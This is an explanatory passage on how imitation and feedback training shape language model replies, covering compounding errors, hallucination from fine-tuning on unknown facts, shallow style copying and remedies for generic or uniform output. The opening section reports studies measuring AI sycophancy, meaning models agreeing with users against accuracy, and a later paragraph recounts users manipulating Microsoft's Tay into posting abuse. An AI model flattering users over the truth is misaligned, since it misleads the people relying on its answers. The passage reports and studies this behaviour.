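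Sycophancy also varies between current models. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) compared 17 of them and found average rates of 40% for the Mistral family, 35% for Qwen, 30% for Gemma, 12% for GPT and 11% for Gemini. More capable models were less sycophantic, whereas older studies cited by Shapira and colleagues found that sycophancy tended to increase with a model's size. Either training has improved or the studies measured different behaviour. The rate also depended on the topic, at 39% for cases about education and 7% for those about the environment.

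Even so, developers who rely on users' ratings face the problem OpenAI had. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) created four assistants by giving GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, different instructions. One put accuracy ahead of agreement, one was gently agreeable, one agreed with almost everything, and one had no special instructions. The researchers repeatedly challenged the assistants on factual questions. The assistant that put accuracy first was right 82% of the time, the one with no special instructions 60%, and the most agreeable one 9%.

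In two further studies, 200 people discussed policy questions with one of the assistants, and 198 others got comments from one on emails they had written. People rated the accurate assistant as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and less trustworthy than the ordinary one. The emails ended up about equally good whichever assistant had helped.

Users did not rate the two agreeable assistants significantly higher than the ordinary one, which already agreed with users' stated views 72% of the time on one test. They apparently disliked disagreement but did not reward extra flattery. They may also have disliked the accurate assistant's manner more than its accuracy, since the instructions changed both. Most of them never saw its advantage on factual questions, because the policy questions had no right answers.

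## What else does a mimic get wrong?

Imitation causes faults besides dull replies. A model can make further mistakes after a first one, make claims it has no basis for, sound more capable than it is, or talk as though it were the other person in the conversation. Feedback can help with all of these, but only if the trainer can recognize the fault.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

During imitation training, a model predicts each word from text that people wrote, but in use it continues from its own text, including its mistakes. Suppose the program that learned from the family's messages greets the father as Bobby, and he types "I'm not Bobby." Nobody in the log confused the two, so the log has no example of what to say next, and the program's second reply may be worse than its first.

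Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Suppose a model imitates an expert and makes a mistake on a fraction ε of steps, as long as it is following the expert's own path. Left to itself for T steps, the model's expected number of extra mistakes has this limit:

extra mistakes ≤ T² × ε

For a conversation of 20 replies and an error rate of 1%, the limit is 4 expected mistakes. If mistakes had no effect on later replies, we would expect only 20 × 0.01, or 0.2. In the worst case, an average error rate of 1% could mean that the first reply is wrong 20% of the time and that the other 19 are always right if the first one was. If a wrong first reply then ruins everything after it, the expected number of mistakes is 0.2 × 20, or 4. At the same error rate, the limit for 40 replies is 16.

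Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger. The learner acts for itself, and the expert then provides the right action for each situation the learner reached. The learner trains on these corrections together with all the earlier examples, and the cycle repeats. They tried this on a racing game and on *Super Mario Bros.* If the expert can recover from a mistake within a few steps, the expected number of mistakes grows in proportion to T instead of T². HAL's trainer did something similar when she edited HAL's own replies.

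Plain imitation can also do better than the older limit suggests. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved this under four conditions:

- The model trains with the logarithmic loss, as language models do.
- It is capable of representing the expert's behaviour exactly.
- It uses the same parameters at every step.
- The expert always does the same thing in the same situation.

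Under these conditions, the chance that the model departs from the expert anywhere in a conversation depends on the number of demonstrations, not on their length. Longer demonstrations contain more evidence, so the error rate per reply falls. Suppose the model has a 10% chance of departing from the expert at some point, and one departure can make every reply wrong. The model then gives at most 2 wrong replies on average in a conversation of 20 replies and at most 4 in a conversation of 40, so the limit doubles with the length rather than quadrupling.

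Foster and colleagues tested this by training copies of programs that controlled a simulated walking figure and played an Atari game. The copies did not do noticeably worse on longer runs. But when the task was to close a series of open brackets in the right order, a simple language task, errors did rise with length. The researchers attribute this to longer strings requiring a more complex expert. Conversation is probably more like the brackets, since the speaker has more to keep track of as it gets longer.

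Conversation also breaks two of the four conditions. First, people vary in what they say, and when the expert varies, the number of demonstrations needed can still grow with the square of the length. Second, a model cannot exactly represent everyone who writes on the internet. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) showed that when a model is too limited to match its source, errors can grow with length even if a better model of the same kind exists. It also proved that no method that trains on a separate loss for each word can fully avoid this. Other methods can in principle, but the one the paper analysed is impractical to compute.

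#### Do large models still have this problem?

In 2020, Paranjape and colleagues still listed declining quality and consistency over a long conversation as a weakness of neural chatbots. Today's models stay coherent for far longer, but their earlier mistakes can still cause new ones.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this with a deliberately easy task in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a list of common words, each with a number between −99 and 99. On every turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. A model that was right 99% of the time on each turn would have a 50% chance of getting through about 69 turns without a mistake. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first turn, but its chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns.

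To find out why, the researchers planted wrong answers in the record of earlier turns. The more wrong answers it contained, the worse the models did on turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect on that turn when the record had no errors, but they also got worse as the planted errors increased.

The learner that Ross and Bagnell described fails because it has reached a situation that wasn't in its training data. These models may instead fail because the situation is familiar. A list full of wrong sums will probably continue with another wrong sum, and a good predictor of text has learned that pattern. A better imitator could therefore still make the same mistake.

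Qwen3 models that had learned through rewards to reason before answering did not have the problem, and their accuracy on turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the rewards may have trained the models to get the task right instead of continuing the text. But the software also removed the models' earlier reasoning from the conversation, and the models did not refer to their previous answers. Deleting earlier turns also helped models without such reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the rewards.

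Ordinary requests can go wrong in a similar way. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) compared 15 models on requests that a simulated user gave either all at once or bit by bit. Performance fell by an average of 39% when the details arrived bit by bit. The models tended to guess the missing details, attempt a full answer too early and then stick to it. Their best attempts were only a little worse than when they got the whole request at once, but the gap between their best and worst attempts was much wider.

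In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attribute this drop to a misunderstanding between user and model rather than a lack of ability, and report that a method aimed at the misunderstanding greatly reduced the drop. The two explanations are compatible, because a model that misreads the first message can then build on that misreading.

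Feedback should suit this fault well, because a model that learns from rewards writes its own replies in training and so encounters its own mistakes. Ranzato and colleagues proposed training with rewards partly for this reason. But if trainers judge only single replies to prompts free of mistakes, the model gets no practice at recovering from them. A user can also help during the conversation. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) notes that models struggle to correct themselves unaided but can often fix an error once told where it is.

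### Invented facts

A demonstration can teach a model to answer questions it has no information about. For example, a common set of trivia questions includes one about where Benedict is located, and the correct answer is Hubbard County. When a person who knows this writes a truthful demonstration, a model that has never encountered the fact can only memorize the answer, and it may also learn to answer such questions by confidently naming a place. Researchers call the resulting invented answers hallucinations.

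*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) tested this with PaLM 2-S, a Google base model. The researchers first collected 170 answers from the model to each question, and counted a fact as unknown if none was right. For Benedict, the model guessed Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on sets of questions and answers with different proportions of unknown facts.

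The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its performance on a separate set of questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the examples. If the researchers stopped training then, the unknown facts did almost no harm, because the model had hardly learned them. After 50 passes, it had learned them all and was worse at answering other questions. With half the examples unknown, accuracy fell from 43.0% to 38.8%.

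The model also got worse at recalling facts it had known well. A copy trained only on unknown facts answered 95.6% of the best-known test questions correctly at the early stopping point, but only 55.8% after 50 passes. The damage also spread between subjects. For example, learning unfamiliar locations could make the model worse at naming the founders of organizations. This suggests that the model had learned a general habit of answering without knowledge.

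*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) points to another possible cause. It reports that after models learn a new fact, they become more likely to produce the words of its answer where they are irrelevant. For example, a model that has learned that Benedict is in Hubbard County might start placing other towns there. Both causes could operate together.

#### Teaching a model to say "I don't know"

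Gekhman and colleagues also replaced the answer to every unknown training question with "I don't know". The table shows the results on test questions at the early stopping point, with half the training examples unknown.

| Demonstrated reply to unknown questions | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 43% | 57% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | 36% | 22% | 41% |

For every 100 questions, the model gave 7 fewer right answers and 35 fewer wrong ones. With further training, the answers it did give stayed 61.8% accurate, while the version trained on the correct answers got worse. The best-known stock reply, "I don't know", is therefore sometimes the best one available.

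Imitation can evidently correct this fault if the demonstrations match what the model knows. But the person writing them doesn't know what the model knows, and finding out took 170 answers per question in the experiment. Meta applied the idea to its Llama 3 models by choosing fine-tuning examples to agree with what the model had learned in pretraining. The experiment used one model and short trivia answers, so its exact figures may not apply to long replies.

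Some invented facts would appear even without fine-tuning. Adam Kalai and three colleagues argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that errors follow from the statistics of pretraining. For example, a model can't work out a stranger's birthday from a general pattern. They showed that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

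They also blamed the way developers score models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so a model that always guesses scores higher than one that admits ignorance. They proposed stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 75%, the deduction is 3 points. An answer with a 90% chance of being right then earns 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 points on average, while one with a 50% chance loses 1 point on average.

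This kind of reward has an advantage over demonstrations because it depends on the model's own answer. The trainer can apply one rule to every question without first finding out what the model knows, but the trainer has to know the right answer. A person who doesn't may prefer a confident, made-up answer, and training on that preference would make the fault worse.

### Manner without ability

In 2023, several groups tried to build cheap rivals to ChatGPT by fine-tuning small open models on its replies. One such model, Vicuna, supposedly reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained similar models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters. Their main training set was conversations that people had already posted online, including about 50,000 from a site where users shared their ChatGPT chats.

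About 70 paid raters compared the copies with ChatGPT without knowing which was which. They judged around 70% of the best copy's replies to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. The researchers were also impressed at first, but became less so after testing the copies' factual knowledge.

| Model | Before copying | After copying general conversations | After copying trivia answers |
|---|---|---|---|
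| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31 on the same questions. Training on general conversations had made the copies less accurate, and adding more of these conversations did not improve their knowledge, programming or problem-solving.

The copies had learned ChatGPT's style instead. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA model also used a list 13% of the time, the most heavily trained copy 81%, and ChatGPT itself, answering a second time, 83%. The share of replies in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. When the researchers asked how one method of reinforcement learning improves on another, the copy gave an introduction, a list of differences and a summary, just as ChatGPT did, but its explanation was completely wrong.

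Style is easier to copy than facts because it appears in every demonstration. A model can learn from thousands of replies to open with an overview and use a list, while a particular fact may appear in only one of them. The copies also trained on roughly a thousandth as much text as is used to pretrain a base model, which is too little to make up for missing knowledge.

Copying trivia answers worked better. ChatGPT wrote 6,000 questions and answers in the style of the test, and training on these raised both models' scores. LLaMA may have learned mainly how to retrieve facts from its earlier training in the form the test required. The gains can be reconciled with the finding that unfamiliar facts encourage invention, because Gudibande and colleagues trained each model for only one pass through the data, and PaLM did best when it had learned the familiar facts and few of the unfamiliar ones.

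The researchers concluded that developers should improve their base models instead of relying on copying. They noted, however, that copying can pass on useful behavior, since their models also became less toxic.

#### What changed when models copied reasoning

Later work showed that a small model can gain ability by imitating a stronger one, at least in mathematics and programming. In January 2025, DeepSeek fine-tuned several smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions produced with its R1 model. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters then solved 72.6% of the problems in a 2024 mathematics competition. When DeepSeek trained the same base model with rewards instead, it solved 47.0%. Olmo 3's Think model also began its post-training by copying other models' reasoning.

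These demonstrations were worked solutions, with intermediate steps the student could reuse on other problems, whereas the ChatGPT conversations often gave only the result. The newer base models were also much stronger, as Gudibande and colleagues had recommended. So the "false promise" of 2023 applied more to general conversations and weak base models than to copying as such, although a worked solution still wouldn't contain the information a model needs to know where Benedict is.

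Training on raters' approval is a poor way to fix empty style, because the raters had failed to notice it. Replacing them with GPT-4 would not have solved the problem, since its judgements showed the same trends. An automatic checker is not affected by tone, and an expert with enough time can look past it. Gudibande and colleagues recommended harder questions and raters who know the subject.

### Copying the wrong person

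A mimic can also copy words that only suit the other speaker, as when a child greets his father as "Bobby" because his father calls him that. Zhang and colleagues call this third-person imitation because their learner copied a teacher who was talking to it, rather than another pupil who was answering the teacher.

The researchers considered training only on what the teacher said after a correct answer, but rejected the idea because even those sentences are from the teacher's point of view. They argued that imitation alone cannot correct the point of view. Adding rewards greatly improved the learner's answers, which is consistent with their argument, but they did not count errors of perspective separately.

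In their combined version, the small network trained on rewards adjusted the program's internal summary of the conversation before the program wrote a reply. The network could also leave the summary unchanged, so the learner kept the teacher's language where it was suitable and changed only what earned a low score.

Developers of today's assistants mostly avoid the problem by choosing whom the model copies. In supervised fine-tuning, the demonstrations come from the assistant's side of the conversation. The text also marks who is speaking, which was not the case in the film subtitles Vinyals and Le used. Feedback is useful here but not essential, because the model can learn the same thing directly from demonstrations with the right point of view.

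Echoing is a simpler version of the same fault. HAL answered "give me the ball" with "ball", which happened to make sense. The results are worse if the other person is hostile. In March 2016, Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter, and users soon had it posting racist and other abusive messages. Some told it to repeat what they typed. Microsoft took Tay offline within a day, apologized, and blamed a coordinated attack by some users on a weakness the company had overlooked. It did not explain in detail how Tay learned, so it is unclear how many of the messages were repetition and how many reflected something Tay had learned from earlier conversations.

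A trainer could have corrected Tay by giving abusive replies a low score, but not if the trainer was one of the users feeding it abuse, who would have rewarded those replies. HAL's single trainer supplied both the language and the rewards, which was safe only because she wanted HAL to learn to talk properly. Developers now usually keep a model's parameters fixed while the public talks to it, and decide afterwards which conversations and ratings to train on. This gives them time to remove abuse, but OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o shows that users' ratings can still make a model worse when no user is hostile.

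## Which remedies make replies more specific, and at what cost?

Developers can make replies less generic by changing what the trainer scores, how training uses those scores, or how people prompt the finished model. Some remedies target stock replies, while others target sameness, where a model gives everyone the same good reply. A remedy for one doesn't necessarily help with the other, and most remedies lower quality somewhat.

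### Scoring specificity separately

A year after proposing to rerank replies by mutual information, Jiwei Li and colleagues trained a chatbot to avoid dull conversations in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation* (2016). They listed eight dull replies, such as "I have no idea", and had two copies of the chatbot talk to each other. A line lost reward if it made one of those replies a likely answer. The reward also discouraged repetition and used mutual information to keep the lines relevant.

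Judges preferred the new chatbot's simulated conversations 72% of the time and the mutual-information version's 12% of the time. For single replies, the margin was only 40% to 36%. The new chatbot sometimes moved to less relevant topics, which the researchers describe as a tradeoff for repeating itself less.

*Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (2020), by Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, introduced Google's chatbot Meena and a way to measure specificity. Raters judged whether each reply made sense and, if it did, whether it was specific to the conversation. "That's nice" makes sense after "I love tennis", but it would also fit many other remarks, whereas a reply about Roger Federer is both sensible and specific. A chatbot's overall score was the average of the percentage of its replies rated sensible and the percentage rated specific.

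To show why the second question matters, the researchers built a trivial program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Raters found 70% of its replies sensible, compared with 62% for DialoGPT, a neural chatbot of the time. But none of its replies were specific, so its combined score was 35%, compared with DialoGPT's 51%. In live conversations, Meena scored 79% and people scored 86%. Meena learned only by imitation, so the score was used to evaluate its replies, not as a reward in training.

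A single approval score can hide this difference. Suppose a stock reply always makes sense, while a more specific one makes sense 80% of the time. If the trainer scores only whether replies make sense, their averages are 1.0 and 0.8, so training favours the stock reply. If the trainer averages that score with one for specificity, and a nonsensical reply gets zero on both, the averages become 0.5 and 0.8. Real trainers do give some credit for specificity, as the people in PRISM-X did, but a single score doesn't show how much.

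Scoring specificity cannot detect sameness, though, because the rater still judges one reply at a time.

### Favouring rare replies that are good enough

DPO usually trains a model on the best and worst of several replies, ignoring whether the best one is also what the model nearly always writes. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, changed how to choose the pair. Their method, DivPO, has four steps:

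1. The model writes many replies to a prompt, and a reward model scores them.
2. The replies with scores near the top form one group, and those with scores near the bottom form another. A setting called ρ determines how much of the range of scores each group covers.
3. A measure of diversity picks the rarest reply in the top group and the most common one in the bottom group.
4. The model trains on this pair with the ordinary DPO loss, treating the first reply as the preferred one.

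Suppose a model's metaphors about time score between 2 and 10, and ρ is 25%. The top group then contains every metaphor that scores at least 8. If several of these compare time to a river, the best scoring 10, and one compares it to a borrowed coat, scoring 8, ordinary DPO trains the model towards the best river metaphor, while DivPO trains it towards the coat metaphor because it is rarer. With ρ at zero, the two methods are identical. The simplest measure of rarity is the model's own probability of writing the reply.

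The researchers first used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to generate 10,000 fictional people, each with a first name, a birthplace and a job. After DPO on freshly written replies, the number of different first names was 12% of the number of valid replies. After DivPO, it was 52%, with about the same average score from the reward model. For the original Llama model, it was 30%, but fewer than half of the replies followed the required format. GPT-4o's replies always followed the format, but its figure was only 3%.

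In a second task, the model listed five words for a story with a given title. With ρ at 30%, DivPO's lists were 74.6% more diverse than DPO's, and their reward scores were 6.4% lower. For the title "The Eyes of the World", 16 lists from the DPO model contained 31 different words, and "witness" appeared 11 times. The DivPO model's lists contained 58 different words. Both sets had the same average reward score, so the difference in variety was not visible from that score alone.

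The gains shrank when the original Llama model turned the lists into stories. At the same setting, the stories had 15% more distinct words than those based on DPO's lists and scored about 2% lower. Raising ρ to 50% increased the gain in distinct words to 30% and the drop in score to 7%.

### Rewarding variety during reinforcement learning

DARLING, a method from 2025, puts variety into the reward itself. The model writes several replies to a prompt, and a classifier groups those with the same meaning. Each reply's reward is its quality multiplied by:

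diversity = (G − g) / (G − 1)

Here G is the number of replies and g is the size of the reply's group. If six of eight replies are river metaphors, each of them gets 2/7, or about 0.29, while a lone coat metaphor gets 1. A river metaphor with a quality of 0.9 then scores 0.26, and a coat metaphor with a quality of 0.7 scores 0.70.

In *Creative Priming*, Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) point out a problem with such rewards. Rewarding the coat makes the model write about coats more often, so the coat stops being new. They instead leave the answering model unchanged and train a second model to write it a short hint for each prompt. They reward the second model when the answers are good, varied and unlike the usual ones.

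They compared this with DARLING and with DGRPO, which measures variety by the distance between embeddings. All three methods used Qwen3-8B and generated 64 replies to each of 100 open-ended prompts. The researchers also tried each method with an extra reward for novelty, meaning distance from the original model's replies. The last column of the table gives the number of different answers that were both good and novel.

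| Method | Quality (0–100) | Different answers | Good, novel and different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 90.5 | 18.1 | – |
| DARLING | 93.6 | 20.5 | 1.8 |
| DARLING with novelty reward | 88.4 | 28.1 | 16.4 |
| DGRPO | 87.5 | 37.1 | 6.0 |
| DGRPO with novelty reward | 77.3 | 33.4 | 7.6 |
| Hints | 88.2 | 39.5 | 16.1 |
| Hints with novelty reward | 85.7 | 45.3 | 22.8 |

DGRPO doubled the number of different answers while lowering quality by three points, but the novelty reward lowered quality by another ten. Generating 64 replies per prompt during DGRPO training, instead of 8, reduced quality to 69.1 and the number of different answers to 24.5.

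The rewards also changed the style of the replies. One prompt asked the model to imagine arriving in a new era and describe the first thing it noticed. After DGRPO, the model answered with one terse line about neon, and after DARLING it wrote a long analysis with a numbered list. Albalak and colleagues found the same styles across the prompts. Given a hint to describe an object that shouldn't exist in the new era, the unchanged model wrote a paragraph about an obsidian tablet with glowing metal in its cracks.

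The hints also worked on four commercial models that were not used in the training. With hints, those models gave 4.5 to 10 times as many different answers, and quality, which a language model judged, rose slightly. The last column of the table somewhat favours the researchers' method, because it measures almost the same thing their hint-writer learned to produce.

### Copying the whole spread of human answers

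Imitation can also target variety if the training data records how often people give each answer. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) used questions from the game show *Family Feud*, which puts each question to 100 people. When asked to name something people read besides books, 49 said magazines and 43 said newspapers. Jo trained a small Llama model to match such percentages instead of copying one correct answer.

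On new questions, the gap between the model's answers and people's fell from about 0.74 to 0.67, where 1 means no overlap. This result is much weaker than the one Skobelev and colleagues got with surveys, probably because *Family Feud* answers don't come from a short list of options.

The training damaged the model's other writing. The model usually stopped a joke before the punchline and cut off about one story in three, probably because every training answer was only a few words long. Its jokes were more varied than before, but more of its stories featured a girl in a village.

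### Editing a reply or explaining the fault

An edit shows a model how to improve a dull reply, which a low score doesn't do. For example, HAL's trainer replaced one word of a reply and kept the rest.

Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu had 18 professional writers edit more than 1,000 paragraphs by language models for *Can AI Writing be Salvaged?* (2024), correcting faults such as clichés, purple prose and unnecessary explanation. For *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025), the same researchers trained a reward model on writers' edits. It agreed with human judgements of writing quality 74% of the time on a test where strong general-purpose models did barely better than chance. When it chose among automatic revisions of a draft, experienced writers preferred the result 66% of the time. This method takes skilled writers' time, since ordinary raters might not notice the faults.

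Trainers can also explain a fault in words. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023), Scheurer, Campos and colleagues had people criticize a model's summaries. The model wrote several revisions based on each criticism, and the researchers fine-tuned it to imitate the revision that followed the criticism best. This worked better than fine-tuning on summaries that people had written. Combining criticism with people's choices between summaries worked better than using either alone.

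*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) compares written feedback with a bare score more directly. After a failed attempt, the model sees an explanation such as an error message. It then learns to write, without the explanation, what it would have written with it, much as Cursor's model learned from written hints. Models trained this way learned faster than those trained by reinforcement learning from scores, and ended up more accurate on science questions, tool use and programming. These tasks have correct answers, so the experiment is better evidence about fixing errors than about avoiding clichés.

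### What a higher temperature can and cannot do

Raising the sampling temperature requires no training. Suppose a model compares time to a river 90% of the time and gives each of ten other metaphors 1% of the time. At a temperature of 2, applied to whole replies, the river's share falls to 49%.

However, changing the temperature doesn't change the order of the metaphors. If people's favourite answer is only the model's third choice, no temperature will make it the first. Jo tested this on opinion surveys, using a distance that is zero when the model's answers match people's. The best single temperature reduced the distance from 0.22 to 0.17, while fine-tuning on people's answers reduced it to 0.13 on new questions.

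In practice, software applies the temperature to each word, so raising it also makes nonsense more likely. Suppose ten sensible next words share 99% of the probability equally, and 50,000 unsuitable ones share the remaining 1% equally. At a temperature of 1.5, the unsuitable words' combined probability rises to 44%. Consistent with this, Lanchantin and colleagues found that higher temperatures sharply reduced the quality of their invented people.

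Software can limit the damage by choosing only among the few most likely words. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Gacha Decoding* with GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. They calculated the effective number of different replies among 128, counting only those of nearly normal quality or better. With a temperature of 3 and each word chosen from the 20 most likely, the number rose from 2.4 to 3.5 for chat questions but fell from 5.3 to 0.4 for stories. A story has many more words than a short answer, so the software has more chances to pick a bad one.

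Users cannot always change the temperature. Geng and colleagues could not adjust it for Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, because neither model allowed changes while reasoning before an answer.

### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the typicality bias, also proposed Verbalized Sampling, a remedy that needs only a different prompt. The user or the software asks the model for, say, five jokes about coffee, each with its probability, and can then pick one at random or in proportion to the stated probabilities.

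A model with little variety gives its most likely joke when asked for one. It may likewise give its most likely list when asked for five, but that list still contains five jokes. Zhang and colleagues argue that asking for each answer's probability also makes the model approximate the range of answers in its pretraining data. The prompt can also ask for unusual replies, for example by requiring every probability to be below 10%.

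In tests, Verbalized Sampling made poems, stories and jokes 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as ordinary prompts did. When asked for a story beginning "Without a goodbye", one model repeatedly wrote about a woman called Elara who had vanished from her home. With Verbalized Sampling, it wrote about an email from a friend, the last star going out, and a DJ collapsing at a dance.

People also rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). The table includes a request for several replies without probabilities.

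| Task | One reply at a time | Plain list | Verbalized Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

The list accounted for nearly all of the improvement in jokes, while asking for probabilities accounted for most of it in stories. These ratings measured variety, not quality. A language model judged that the basic version of the method lowered quality somewhat. The drop was smaller in larger models, which also gained more variety.

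Later tests have found less benefit from asking for probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that GPT-4o covered 93% of the possible answers to simple questions when asked for a plain list of up to 100, and 87% with Verbalized Sampling. A small Llama model covered slightly more with Verbalized Sampling, 94% compared with 92%. Geng and colleagues found that plain lists often did better on newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. They had tuned the length of the lists and generated up to 512 replies per prompt, far more than most earlier studies. Albalak and colleagues found that Verbalized Sampling made recent models' replies more varied but lowered the judged quality of replies from both GPT models they tried.

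Geng and colleagues' own method, Gacha Decoding, leaves the random choices to a separate program. To write a story about a dog, the model first decides which details to settle, such as the setting and the dog's role. It lists options for the setting, and the program picks one at random. The model then lists roles that suit that setting, and so on until it has a plan. On open-ended chat with Opus 4.8, Gacha Decoding needed about a twentieth as many replies to match the variety of 256 from Verbalized Sampling, and about 55 replies to match 256 from plain lists. Each reply takes more computation, however, because the model has to list options several times before it starts writing.

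The separate program matters because models are poor at choosing randomly. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) gives the example of a model that picked the digit 3 in 94.5% of 200 runs. When Geng and colleagues let Opus 4.8 choose from its own lists, it favoured options near the middle, and the variety of its chat replies fell by half.

### Can later fixes reach a preference from pretraining?

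Fortier and colleagues, who found that base models already have favourite answers, doubt that changes made after pretraining can solve the problem alone. Karouzos and colleagues have similar doubts about changes made when the model is used, because making Olmo's Think model answer without reasoning did not restore its variety.

Results from better prompts weaken both objections. On a poetry task, Zhang and colleagues measured a diversity of 45% for the base model behind Tülu 3 70B. With ordinary prompts, diversity fell to 21% after supervised fine-tuning and 11% after preference learning. Verbalized Sampling raised the diversity of the model after preference learning to about 30%, recovering more than half of the loss. So post-training left much of the variety in the model but made it harder to obtain by asking for one poem.

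Some preferences also come from post-training and may be easier to remove. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes how Hamilton and Mimno traced one open model's stories about a character called Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. Developers could filter out such stories, though the model might then repeat something else it learned in pretraining.

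Prompting does not remove a model's favourite reply, however. Someone who asks Tülu for a single poem will still get much the same poem as everyone else, and two people who each ask for five jokes may get the same five. Geng and colleagues note that the differences between separate lists still depend on the model's own randomness, so they randomize each decision in the plan.

Training can change the default itself. Lanchantin and colleagues took a finished assistant that named more than one in ten of its invented people Astrid and trained it with DivPO, which spread its choice of names much more evenly. This worked even though nobody knew whether pretraining or post-training had made Astrid the favourite. But the researchers trained and tested the model on the same request, so the result doesn't show that its metaphors about time also became more varied.
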